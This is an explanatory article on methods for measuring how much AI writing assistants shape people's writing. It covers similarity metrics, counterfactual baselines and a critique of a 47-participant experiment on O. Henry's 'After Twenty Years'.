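# Measuring how much AI writing assistants shape the text people produce

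## What it means for an AI to shape a person's writing

An AI writing assistant is a program that offers text, outlines, edits or feedback while a person writes. Most current assistants run on large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. Over a billion people have adopted these models, most commonly for writing, editing and generating ideas, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). A suggestion is any text the assistant shows the writer, from a phrase to a full draft. When a writer pastes in a suggestion, anyone who has both texts can see the match. But a suggestion can also affect a text that contains none of its sentences, which is much harder to measure.

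In an experiment at Simon Fraser University, Welzel and Vincent (2026, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*) had people read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years". Bob, a wanted man, returns to the site of an old restaurant to keep a promise to meet his friend Jimmy, who is now a policeman. Participants had to judge whether Bob's wait was wise or misguided, use two details from the story, and conclude something about friendship versus duty. Some could see an AI's paragraph as they wrote. The AI's paragraph described Bob's wait as a mix of "admirable loyalty" and misguided hope, used the thousand miles he travelled as its first piece of evidence, and ended with the thought that duty may demand sacrifices.

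Suppose a writer reads all this, copies none of it, and types the following (an invented answer):

> Bob was faithful to travel all that way, but foolish to assume Jimmy would still be the man he remembered. Jimmy puts his job first when he has to choose, and I think O. Henry wants us to agree with him.

A plagiarism checker would find no copied text, but the passage gives the same verdict as the AI's paragraph (good heart, bad judgement), uses the long journey as evidence again and ends on the same moral. The AI may have shaped these choices. But the prompt had already asked for a verdict, some details and a moral about duty, in that order, and many people who never saw the AI's paragraph would have made the same choices.

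### The forms that help can take

The AI's paragraph about Bob was a full draft, but assistants also help in other ways. With inline completion, the assistant proposes the next few words at the cursor and the writer accepts or ignores them. *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022) distinguishes completion by word, by phrase and by sentence. In a chat, the writer types requests, often in a separate window, and takes whatever seems useful back to the document. When the assistant produces a full draft, the writer edits it, which translators have long called post-editing. An outline gives the writer headings or points to turn into prose.

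The assistant can also rewrite what the person has already written. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes tools that shorten, extend or restyle a selected passage inside the document, and notes that this process gets tedious in long texts. In its survey of design strategies, *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) distinguishes systems that replace the old text immediately from those that propose a new version, which the writer has to bring in. Other systems give only feedback, and the writer does all the revising.

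Two labels, "direct answer" and "scaffold", cover much of this range. A direct answer is finished prose that does the task, like the paragraph about Bob. A scaffold is an outline or a set of prompts that the writer must fill in. Welzel and Vincent used a scaffold for their other task, retelling the story's final scene from Jimmy's point of view. It had five steps with headings, from Jimmy's arrival to his lasting feelings, and contained no prose that writers could borrow.

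The form of assistance matters partly because it changes what the writer is doing when the help arrives. *Reactive Writers* (2026) finds that inline completions capture attention and interrupt ideas the writer is still forming, because they appear quickly and right beside the cursor. It recommends keeping them for moments when the writer's direction is clear, and moving suggestions that might change the topic or stance to a sidebar. The form also affects measurement. An inline completion can leave a clear record of what the writer accepted, whereas a chat in another window may leave no trace in the document. Rewriting is hard to measure for a different reason. The suggestion consists largely of the writer's own words, so it will resemble the final text however little the assistant contributed.

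### Adoption, reliance, overreliance and homogenisation

People often use these words loosely, and it is easy to measure one of them and then draw a conclusion about another.

Adoption is how much of the suggestion's wording, structure, meaning or tone carries over into the final text. This definition follows Welzel and Vincent, who use the word descriptively, without implying blame. Because adoption is a relation between the suggestion and the final text, a researcher who has both can try to score it.

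Reliance is how much of the work of writing the person leaves to the assistant. It concerns the process, so the finished text may reveal little about it. It also differs from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust a tool and still rely on it to meet a deadline. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance as the fraction of steps the tool saves. If a job took n steps with the tool and would have taken m steps without it, the score is (m − n)/m. A person who needed 12 steps for a job that would otherwise have taken 20 gets a score of 0.4.

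Not everyone thinks one number will do. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, built a questionnaire, tried it on 382 undergraduates, and set out four types of reliance:

- **Strategic:** the student plans how to use the tool and checks what comes out.
- **Instrumental:** the student hands over small surface jobs and keeps the thinking.
- **Dependent:** the student hands over nearly everything, including the ideas and the argument.
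- **Dialogic:** the student works through the text in conversation with the tool and remains its author.

The objection has merit. Two students could save the same number of steps, one by handing off the proofreading and the other by handing off the argument, and few teachers would consider those equivalent. Padmakumar and colleagues partly address this by also labelling the kind of work the person handed off at each step.

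Writers can rely on an assistant more or less than their adoption of its text suggests. A writer who asks a chatbot for a thesis and three supporting reasons, then writes every sentence alone, has left the hardest part of the work to the assistant, though the essay may share few words with the chatbot's response. If a writer drafts a whole essay and accepts an assistant's light grammatical corrections, the final text is almost identical to the assistant's version even though the writer did nearly all the work.

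Overreliance is reliance that harms something the writer or others care about, such as accuracy, learning or faithful expression. A similarity score alone cannot identify it, because someone must also judge whether the reliance does harm. Borrowing the AI's verdict defeats the purpose if a teacher set the question about Bob to see how a student reasons, but using the AI for two sentences in a book club email probably harms no one.

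Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of texts across different writers, so nobody can detect it from a single essay. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that each person's text may get better while the collection becomes less varied, with the same claims, examples or phrasing recurring. High adoption doesn't guarantee homogenisation, because writers who each received very different suggestions could all borrow heavily and still produce varied essays.

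### Why the usual test of overreliance fails for essays

Most research on overreliance comes from decisions with a right answer, and there the test is neat. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases into four:

| First answer | AI's advice | Participant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |
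| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Incorrect self-reliance, or underreliance |

In a study of teams answering questions with AI help, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct, and that people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. So these teams erred more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. A count of how often people agreed with the AI would not have shown this.

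The test needs a correct answer and a moment when the person accepts or rejects the advice, and essays have neither. "Bob was misguided" and "Bob was right to come" are both defensible readings. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people rely on different-sized pieces of generated text. A writer may keep the topic, reject a factual claim and borrow one phrase, all from the same paragraph. In a long exchange, it is also hard to tell which turn influenced the writer.

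Researchers can make the error test partly usable by planting mistakes in the AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of ways to make people stop and think during AI-assisted writing, used five tasks, three of them with inserted errors, and counted a failure to notice an error as overreliance. This doesn't help with suggestions that contain no errors, and Welzel and Vincent had checked theirs for accuracy beforehand. By the error test, nobody in their experiment could have overrelied on the AI, however much of its text ended up in their answers.

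### The text nobody can observe

In the two-answer test, participants answer once before they see any advice, so the researcher has a record of what they thought without the AI. With an essay, the researcher has no such record, yet every measure of influence on writing depends on what the person would have written without the assistant.

The effect of an AI suggestion on a person's essay is the difference between a property of the essay written after seeing the suggestion and the same property of the essay that the same person would have written without it. In the notation of *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), this effect is Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), where u is the person, t is the treatment (seeing the suggestion) and c is the comparison (not seeing it). Only one of the two essays is ever written, so nobody can observe the effect directly, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem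 of Causal Inference".

Sometimes it is reasonable to try both conditions on the same subject. Holland's example is a light switch, which you can flick on and off to learn what it does, as long as the room behaves the same way each time and the first flick doesn't affect the second. This doesn't work with a child who has spent a year on a new arithmetic programme, because the child can't have that year again. Writers are more like the child, since someone who has read the AI's verdict on Bob can't go back to not having read it. Reversing the order doesn't fully solve this, because a person who writes alone first and then sees the suggestion is revising a finished answer, and people may treat a suggestion quite differently when they already have a draft to defend.

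Holland's other solution is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on each individual. Researchers randomly assign some writers to see the suggestion and others to write without it, then compare the two groups' averages. Welzel and Vincent's version uses a no-AI baseline, which measures how closely answers resemble the suggestion when the writers never saw it. If the average similarity were, hypothetically, 0.65 without the suggestion and 0.70 with it, the suggestion would have added about 0.05 on average. But we can't tell from the averages whether a particular assisted writer who scored 0.70 would have scored the same without the suggestion.

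A third approach is to simulate what the person would have done without AI. For the offloading score, Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model to reconstruct how an average user would have done each assisted step alone. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of these reconstructed steps plausible. This is encouraging, but a plausible step for an average user may differ from what a particular person would have done. The study's participants were also programmers, and programming divides into steps more readily than essay writing does.

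### Turning texts into numbers

To compare an essay with a suggestion, a program first splits both into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2024) defines an n-gram as a sequence of n words, and researchers also use the term for a sequence of n tokens. "Bob waited for Jimmy" contains three 2-grams ("Bob waited", "waited for", "for Jimmy") and two 3-grams. Two people will share many short n-grams by chance, but a shared run of ten words is much less likely to be a coincidence.

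The invented answer about Bob would score low on any such count, so researchers also want something that responds to meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a word or a text, so that similar ones lie close together. Cosine similarity scores how closely two such lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The formula is

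cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a: the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

In a simplified example, the list for each essay contains only its counts of "loyalty" and "duty". Essay A has 3 and 4, and essay B has 4 and 3. The top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each list has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Essay C mentions loyalty five times and duty never, so its cosine with A is 15/25 = 0.6. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calculates cosines from real counts of neighbouring words in Wikipedia and gets 0.996 for "digital" and "information", compared with 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Current embeddings are longer, often hundreds of numbers, and the individual numbers have no clear meaning.

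A raw cosine similarity means little without knowing what unrelated or unassisted texts of similar length would score. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.924 under one embedding model, 0.520 under a second and 0.111 under a third. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that two texts are "90% the same", since it would be slightly below average under the first model and remarkably high under the third. Text length also affects the score. Under the first model, the same comments averaged 0.904 when cut to ten words and 0.968 when cut to 150.

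Studies that compare two groups of scores usually report an effect size and a p-value. An effect size such as Cohen's d expresses the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are, so a d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the assistant made no difference.

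Researchers often call a result significant when p falls below 0.05, which should happen about one time in twenty when there is no effect. That rate holds only if the statistical method suits the data. Liu and Shu simulated monthly comment data with no underlying change, and 10 to 15% of the runs still produced a p-value below 0.05. They concluded that a p-value near 0.02 from that design is weak evidence.

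## Scoring a text against the suggestion: words, structure, meaning and tone

Welzel and Vincent scored every answer in their experiment, assisted or not, in four ways for similarity to the AI's suggestion for that task. They describe the scores as measures of wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. They wanted several scores because an AI can influence a writer's wording, organisation or tone separately. But separate scores can show this only if each one measures what it is named after, and the structural score in particular does not.

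A short sentence can stand in for the AI's paragraph about Bob: "Bob's long wait shows loyal but misguided hope." Suppose one writer answers, "Bob's wait was loyal but foolish," and another answers, "He stayed faithful yet deluded for two decades." Both writers agree with the suggestion, but only the first reuses words from it.

### Jaccard similarity

The simplest score ignores everything about a text except which words appear in it. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either:

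J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical vocabulary). Welzel and Vincent extracted the words with a pattern that keeps letters and apostrophes and drops digits and punctuation. The stand-in suggestion has eight words and the first answer has six. They share four ("Bob's", "wait", "loyal" and "but"), which leaves 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 distinct words and a score of 4/10 = 0.4. The second answer shares no words with the suggestion and scores 0, although it expresses the same judgement of the same man.

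The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to borrowing. The invented answer that begins "Bob was faithful to travel all that way" and the AI's full paragraph contain 136 distinct words between them and share 12, which gives a score of 0.09. The shared words are "Bob", "Jimmy", "the", "to", "that", "but", "he", "his", "him", "when", "has" and "and". Almost any English answer about these two characters would contain most of them. Researchers often delete such common words before counting, but Welzel and Vincent don't mention doing so.

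Differences in length also distort Jaccard scores. Two texts can't share more distinct words than the smaller vocabulary contains, so the highest possible score is the smaller number of distinct words divided by the larger. The AI's paragraph about Bob has 112 distinct words. An answer with 40 distinct words, all of them from that paragraph, would score only 40/112 = 0.36. An answer with 112 distinct words, just over half of them (59) from the paragraph, would also score 0.36. The outline for the creative task has 43 distinct words, so a retelling with 150 distinct words could not score above 0.29 even if it used every word in the outline.

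One remedy is to divide by the number of distinct words in the answer alone. The first writer would then get 1.0 and the second 0.53, which is closer to what most people mean by copying. With the ordinary Jaccard score, comparing answers to the same task is safer than comparing answers across tasks. Even then, assistance may change how much people write. In Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment, which Liu and Shu reanalysed, the AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17% longer. Welzel and Vincent don't report the lengths of their participants' answers.

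### The part-of-speech score

To compute the second score, POS TF-ISF cosine, a program labels each word with its part of speech and joins that label to the word's dictionary form, or lemma. "Waited" and "waits" both become "wait + verb", while the "wait" in "Bob's long wait" becomes "wait + noun". Each text becomes a list of weights for these terms, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two lists. The score ranges from 0 to 1 because the weights are never negative.

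TF-ISF stands for term frequency and inverse sentence frequency. In its usual form, the weight of a term t is

weight(t) = tf(t) × log(N / sf(t))

where tf(t) is how often the term occurs in the text, N is the number of sentences in some collection, and sf(t) is the number of those sentences that contain the term. A term that occurs in every sentence gets a weight of zero, because log(1) = 0. A rare term counts for more.

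Without this weighting, and ignoring the possessive ending, the suggestion has eight terms, the first answer has six, and they share four. The cosine is 4/√(8 × 6) = 0.58. Suppose the collection contains ten sentences, "Bob" occurs in all of them, and the other terms occur only in the suggestion and the answer. With base-10 logarithms, "Bob" gets a weight of 0, the three other shared terms get log(10/2) = 0.70 each, and terms that occur in only one of the two get log(10/1) = 1. The cosine falls to 0.34. If the collection contained only the suggestion and the answer, every shared term would get log(2/2) = 0, and the score would be 0 however much the writer had copied.

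So the result depends heavily on which sentences go into the collection, and Welzel and Vincent don't say which they used or give their version of the formula. Their average scores on this measure were all below 0.07, which would be surprisingly low for English texts about the same story if common terms counted in full. The weighting probably removed much of the overlap.

The larger problem is the label "structural alignment", because the score counts terms and ignores their order. If a writer moved the moral to the beginning of an answer and the verdict to the end, the score would stay the same. It doesn't measure grammatical structure either. "Jimmy's choice was harsh but fair" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Bob's wait was loyal but foolish", yet the only terms they share are "be" and "but". The paraphrase about two decades still scores 0.

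This matters most for the creative task, with its five-step outline. A writer could follow all five steps in order, using none of the outline's words, and get a "structural" score of zero. A researcher would have to label what each passage does (arrival, recognition, conflict and so on) and compare the order of the labels with the outline to detect that the writer had followed it.

Welzel and Vincent took the method from Vani and Gupta (2015), who were trying to detect plagiarism. Vani and Gupta tested combinations of four similarity measures, including cosine, with and without part-of-speech tags. The score suits that task because changing "waits" to "waited" doesn't hide the copying. It is best treated as a second measure of wording, less sensitive than Jaccard to word endings and more sensitive to parts of speech.

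### Sentence-BERT similarity

Only the third score has much chance of detecting the similarity between "loyal but misguided" and "faithful yet deluded". It uses a method from *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) to turn each text into an embedding. A language model produces a list of numbers for every token, taking the surrounding words into account. The program then averages these lists (mean pooling) to get one embedding for the whole text. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which can in principle range from −1 to 1.

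Averaging alone works badly, so Reimers and Gurevych trained the model further on about a million sentence pairs. People had labelled each pair by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. During training, the model embeds each sentence separately, and a small classifier predicts the label from the two embeddings and the differences between them. Afterwards, researchers discard the classifier and compare the embeddings by cosine similarity. Across seven sets of sentence pairs, the average rank correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.55 for plain averaging with BERT, the language model they started from, and 0.74 for the trained version based on RoBERTa, a related model. Welzel and Vincent used a trained version of the RoBERTa kind.

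Most of those pairs were descriptive sentences, but Bob's case calls for an argument. Reimers and Gurevych also tested 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. When they trained the base-sized model on examples from all three topics, its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.74. When they trained it on two topics and tested it on the third, the correlation fell to 0.51. A weighted word count with no training scored 0.43, and InferSent, an earlier embedding model trained on the same kind of labelled pairs, scored 0.27. They explain that the model has to summarise each argument without seeing the other, so it can't compare them word by word.

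These scores pick up topic most easily. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* gives an example in which a newer model scores three sentences against the question of which planet is known as the Red Planet: 0.61 for one about Mars's reddish colour, 0.44 for one about Jupiter's size, and 0.19 for one about photosynthesis. The Jupiter sentence doesn't help answer the question, but it is about planets. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, every answer was about the same story. As the two researchers had expected, even the answers by people who never saw the suggestion averaged 0.64.

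Embeddings are also poor at telling agreement from disagreement. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that are identical except that one says funding "may" be available and the other says "may very well". Their cosine was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one of the sentences was negated. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem partly to the usual definition of similarity, which counts two texts on the same topic as somewhat alike and ignores negation. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), deleting the verbs that specified a stance, such as whether to find arguments for or against a claim, hardly changed the scores of models without special training. Further training made the models more sensitive to stance but worse at representing the topic.

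None of these studies tested the model that Welzel and Vincent used, whose training did include contradictory sentences. But those sentences were used to train a classifier to recognise contradictions, and nothing in the training directly required contradictory sentences to have a low cosine similarity. Embeddings do carry some information about opinions. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) finds that people on deliberation platforms were more likely to approve of statements whose embeddings were close to their own, but it also notes that people who agree may write about similar topics in similar words. A high score for an answer about Bob is therefore weak evidence that the writer adopted the AI's verdict.

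### An outdated embedding model

The model was roberta-base-nli-mean-tokens, an odd choice for 2026. PromptLayer's *roberta-base-nli-mean-tokens*, a summary of the model's details, lists it as deprecated and recommends against using it in new projects because newer models produce better embeddings. The official card for a larger model from the same family, Sentence Transformers' *nli-bert-large*, says, "Please don't use it as it produces sentence embeddings of low quality." According to Sentence Transformers' *NLI Models*, this type of model works well for "coarse-grained similarity", but distinguishing one answer about Bob from another requires a finer measure.

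Other recent studies of AI-assisted writing use newer models. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, chose seven before running their tests, including all-mpnet-base-v2, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and EmbeddingGemma-300m, as well as two intended to capture style. Liu and Shu also used all-mpnet-base-v2, which Sentence Transformers rates as the best of its general-purpose models. That model was trained on more than a billion pairs of texts, roughly a thousand times as many as the older model. A newer model may not suit a particular task, even if it ranks well on a general leaderboard. Jo and Raghavan used several models because, they say, there is no standard choice.

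The older model also accepts at most 128 tokens, which could affect the results directly. The AI's paragraph about Bob has 155 words, and each word takes up at least one token. With punctuation included, the limit falls in the fourth of the paragraph's five sentences, and the moral about duty and sacrifice is in the fifth. Unless Welzel and Vincent changed the setting or split the text, neither of which they mention, the fifth sentence had no effect on the embedding score, so the score could not have detected a writer who borrowed only the moral.

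Comparing assisted and unassisted writers still has some value, since the same flawed measure was used for both groups. When Liu and Shu reanalysed Doshi and Hauser's stories, the assisted ones were more alike under all three embedding models they tried, including one that hadn't been trained to compare sentences. They credit the experiment's strong design, which assigned writers at random. But a crude measure can still miss a small effect. Of Welzel and Vincent's four scores, only the embedding score showed no statistically significant overall difference, and the choice of model may be part of the reason.

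### Sentiment match

For the fourth score, Welzel and Vincent split each text into sentences and ran them through the Python library TextBlob. TextBlob gives each sentence a polarity from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), largely by averaging preset values for the words it recognises. The researchers then compared the answer's "positive", "negative" and "neutral" labels with the suggestion's to produce a score from 0 to 1.

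Welzel and Vincent call this "aspect sentiment match", a term from research on summarising reviews. In that research, an aspect is a feature of the product, such as a phone's battery or screen, and a reviewer may like one and hate the other. *Aspect and Sentiment Aware Abstractive Review Summarization*, by Yang, Qu and colleagues, therefore describes a system that represents aspect words and sentiment words separately. In an answer about Bob, the aspects might be his loyalty, his judgement and Jimmy's decision. But Welzel and Vincent describe a polarity for each sentence and don't explain how they identified an aspect.

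They also leave out the rule for pairing sentences, which can greatly change the score. Suppose the suggestion has three sentences, labelled positive, negative and neutral in that order, and the answer has two, labelled negative and positive. If a program pairs the sentences by position, neither pair matches and the score is 0. If it checks whether each sentence in the answer has a match anywhere in the suggestion, both do and the score is 1. If it compares every sentence in the answer with every sentence in the suggestion, two of the six pairs match and the score is 0.33.

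If the three tone labels were equally common and fell at random, any two sentences would match a third of the time, but the group averages in the experiment ranged from about 0.01 to 0.15. The labels in the answers may have been very different from those in the suggestions, or the rule may have counted a match only when two sentences also shared an aspect. In the second case, the score would depend partly on shared wording, and a rise in it would not show that the AI had affected the writer's tone. The description also gives no polarity cut-off between neutral and the other two labels, so another researcher could not reproduce the score from it.

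Even with a clear rule, polarity is a narrow measure of tone. "Loyal" and "foolish" may cancel out, so a firm but mixed verdict could get the same neutral label as a plain statement of fact. "Bob was an admirable friend" and "Jimmy was an admirable policeman" are both positive, although their writers may take opposite sides. Polarity also barely captures formality, irony or confidence. The outline is harder still to score, because its headings are fragments such as "Jimmy's lasting feelings", which contain little sentiment for an answer to match.

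### Edit distance and longest common subsequence

Two other common measures do consider word order. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Programs usually count characters, but the method works equally well with words. To turn the stand-in suggestion into "Bob's wait was loyal but foolish", an editor would delete "long" and "hope", change "shows" to "was" and change "misguided" to "foolish", for a total of four edits. Dividing by the length of the longer text, here eight words, gives a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing kept in place).

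A longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is "Bob's … wait … loyal … but", which has four words. Rouge-L, one of the measures that Jo and Raghavan use, combines the share of each text that the subsequence covers into a single score. When both texts count equally, the score is twice the length of the subsequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts, or 8/14 = 0.57.

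The table compares four possible answers with "Bob's long wait shows loyal but misguided hope". The part-of-speech scores leave out the sentence-frequency weights.

| Answer | Jaccard | Part-of-speech cosine | Word edits | Common subsequence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's wait was loyal but foolish | 0.40 | 0.58 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Foolish but loyal was Bob's wait | 0.40 | 0.58 | 7 | 0.29 |
| He stayed faithful yet deluded for two decades | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
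| Bob's long wait shows loyal but sensible hope | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |

The last answer has the strongest match on every measure even though it rejects the AI's verdict, while the third has the weakest even though it accepts the verdict completely. This ranking is right for a teacher checking whether a student copied sentences, because the last writer plainly reused the AI's sentence, but it is backwards for someone who wants to know whether the AI changed the student's mind about Bob.

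Edit distance is most useful when the writer starts from the AI's draft. Mao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Token-Level Steering for LLM Personalized Co-Writing*, use it alongside keystroke counts to estimate how much editing people would need to do to get the text they want. Edit distance is less useful when the writer rearranges the draft, because moving a paragraph takes a few seconds but counts as deleting every word and typing it again. The common subsequence score also handles rearranged text poorly, though it works well when a writer copies a sentence and adds words in the middle.

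Editing can also remove the shared wording that word-based scores detect while leaving other similarities in place. In Jo and Raghavan's short-story experiment, the AI's first drafts were much more alike in wording than the writers' final stories. After editing, the assisted stories were hardly more alike in wording than stories by people working alone, but most embedding scores still showed a difference.

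## An experiment with 47 writers and a no-AI baseline

In their experiment on O. Henry's story, Welzel and Vincent scored both assisted and unassisted answers so that they could subtract the similarity found without AI help. They presented the results in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 54 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The participants read "After Twenty Years" and then did two writing tasks. In the analytical task, they evaluated Bob's decision to wait, and in the creative task, they rewrote the final scene from Jimmy's point of view. Everyone had an AI suggestion for one task and wrote the other alone. The researchers varied which task came first and which one came with the suggestion. Their published averages imply that 24 people had help with the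 analytical task and 23 with the creative one.

The help for the analytical task was a direct answer, the finished paragraph about Bob. The help for the creative task was the five-step outline, followed by a sentence advising the writer to explore both Jimmy's conflict between friendship and duty and how he chooses "a compassionate yet responsible path".

Two small pilots shaped this design. In the first, five people worked against a time limit and produced short, superficial answers. The second had 11 people and no time limit. By the main experiment, the researchers had also removed the words "brief" and "short" from the instructions and added a small bonus for fuller reflections. They had also switched from comparing separate groups to having each person write once with AI help and once without, which they hoped would make the results less sensitive to differences in writing ability.

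They told participants not to use outside AI tools, then checked pasted text and completion times and excluded seven of 54 people (13%) for apparently using them, which left 47. They cite a higher estimate, that 33 to 46% of crowd workers use language models for writing tasks, but it came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and this experiment recruited through Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on both sites and suspected AI use in 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked a separate group on Prolific to avoid AI, they found no suspected cases.

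So most of the remaining 47 probably wrote their own answers. Checks on pasted text would miss anyone who retyped an AI's answer, though Xu and Malkin see little reason to do this, since it saves no time. If a few people in the unassisted group did use AI undetected, their answers would probably resemble the AI's suggestion more than answers written without AI would, and the experiment would underestimate the suggestion's effect.

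### How the baseline works

In the analytical task, the researchers compared every answer with the same AI-written paragraph about Bob. The 23 people who wrote without seeing it had an average Jaccard score (overlap in vocabulary) of 0.104. This is the no-AI baseline, which Welzel and Vincent call a "counterfactual baseline". The 24 people who saw the paragraph averaged 0.128. Only the difference, 0.024, counts as evidence of influence, because people writing in English about Bob, Jimmy, loyalty and duty average 0.104 without seeing the AI's paragraph.

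An excess of 0.024 is small in practice. The AI's paragraph has 112 distinct words, so an answer with 80 would need to share about 18 of them to score 0.104 and about 22 to score 0.128. On average, the suggestion therefore added roughly four shared words per answer. The effect is large by the usual statistical standard (a Cohen's d of 0.90) because scores within each group varied little.

The method has precedents. In *Inspiration through Observation*, Roemmele (2021) asked 23 people to write sentences containing three given words, first alone and then with five computer-generated examples on the screen. Roemmele then compared all the sentences with the examples. The average similarity was 0.921 before people saw the examples and 0.923 afterwards, a tiny but statistically significant rise. Because the examples could not have influenced sentences written before anyone saw them, Roemmele attributed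 the rise to seeing them. But everyone wrote alone first, and people may write differently on a second attempt at the same prompt even without examples. Welzel and Vincent guarded against this by varying the order.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) used almost the same baseline in a larger experiment. It randomly assigned 293 people to write very short stories with or without access to AI story ideas, and compared each unaided story with an AI idea that another writer had received on the same topic. The similarity between them averaged 82.85 on a scale of 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the average by 4.29 points, and access to five raised it by 4.11. These comparisons drew on a pool of AI ideas, whereas Welzel and Vincent used one suggestion for each of their two tasks, so their results could depend on quirks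 of those two texts. A paragraph with a more unusual reading of Bob might have had a lower baseline and a more visible effect on the writing.

The baseline can also come from a simulation. *Inspo* (2023), a study of a tool for writing with crowd workers and AI, paired random drafts with random suggestions 1,000 times. This shows how much overlap to expect by chance, but it doesn't show what people would write on the same task without help.

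With a group of real unaided writers, the researcher can subtract everything the two groups share: the story, the prompt, common English words, and any tendency of the scoring method to give high or low numbers. But the subtraction works only for averages. With an effect of 0.90 and roughly bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person who saw the AI's paragraph would outscore a randomly chosen person who didn't about 74% of the time. In the other 26% of pairs, the person who never saw the paragraph would write the answer closer to it. A teacher therefore can't tell from one essay's score of 0.128 whether its writer saw the AI's paragraph.

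The excess also measures only movement towards the suggestion. Someone who reads the AI's paragraph and avoids its phrases has responded to it too, but lowers the group's average. The group with help includes people who ignored it, so the result is the average effect of showing people a suggestion, which may be smaller than the effect on those who used it.

### The scores

The table gives the average similarity to the suggestion, first without AI help and then with it. The labels in the first column are Welzel and Vincent's, although their "structure" score is a second measure of wording.

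| Score | Both tasks | Analytical task (full paragraph) | Creative task (outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (Jaccard) | 0.093 → 0.108 (p = 0.050) | 0.104 → 0.128 (p = 0.003) | 0.082 → 0.087 (p = 0.582) |
| "Structure" (part-of-speech) | 0.025 → 0.042 (p = 0.029) | 0.035 → 0.061 (p = 0.022) | 0.015 → 0.021 (p = 0.393) |
| Meaning (embedding) | 0.642 → 0.676 (p = 0.086) | 0.670 → 0.707 (p = 0.257) | 0.615 → 0.643 (p = 0.129) |
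| Sentiment match | 0.040 → 0.092 (p = 0.004) | 0.070 → 0.147 (p = 0.002) | 0.011 → 0.036 (p = 0.021) |

All 12 comparisons show a shift towards the suggestion. In the analytical task, three of the four scores rose significantly. In the creative task, only sentiment match rose significantly, from a baseline close to zero.

One p-value in the table comes from the paper's text, because the paper's own table has an error. Its row for meaning in the analytical task lists a difference of 0.026 and a p-value of 0.022, which are the figures for structure in the row above, probably copied by mistake. The two averages in the meaning row actually differ by 0.037, and the text gives p = 0.257. The text must be right, because the effect size in the same row (0.335), with groups of 24 and 23, implies a p-value of about 0.26. A reader who trusted the table would wrongly conclude that the AI's paragraph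 had significantly shifted the meaning of people's answers.

### What people said they took

After the task with help, participants explained whether and how they had used the suggestion. Thirty-seven of the 47 said they had used it. Of those, 22 mentioned that it gave them direction and 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing. Twenty-eight of the 47 said they would have done the task differently without the suggestion. Fifteen people said the ideas or content would have been different, and 11 said the wording or grammar would have been.

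These counts are rough. The first author sorted the replies into categories devised while reading them, and the second author reviewed the results, but they didn't measure how often two independent readers would agree. The second question also asks people to describe a text they never wrote.

Of the 23 people who had the outline, 22 said they used it, compared with 15 of the 24 who had the finished paragraph. Yet the paragraph clearly changed the wording scores and the outline hardly did. People may have taken the outline's ideas and sequence of events, which these scores barely detect, in which case the scores missed much of its influence. Or people may be more willing to admit using an outline than a finished answer, in which case the self-reports understate the paragraph's influence. Welzel and Vincent didn't compare each person's account with that person's scores, so the experiment doesn't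 show which explanation is right.

### Workload and time

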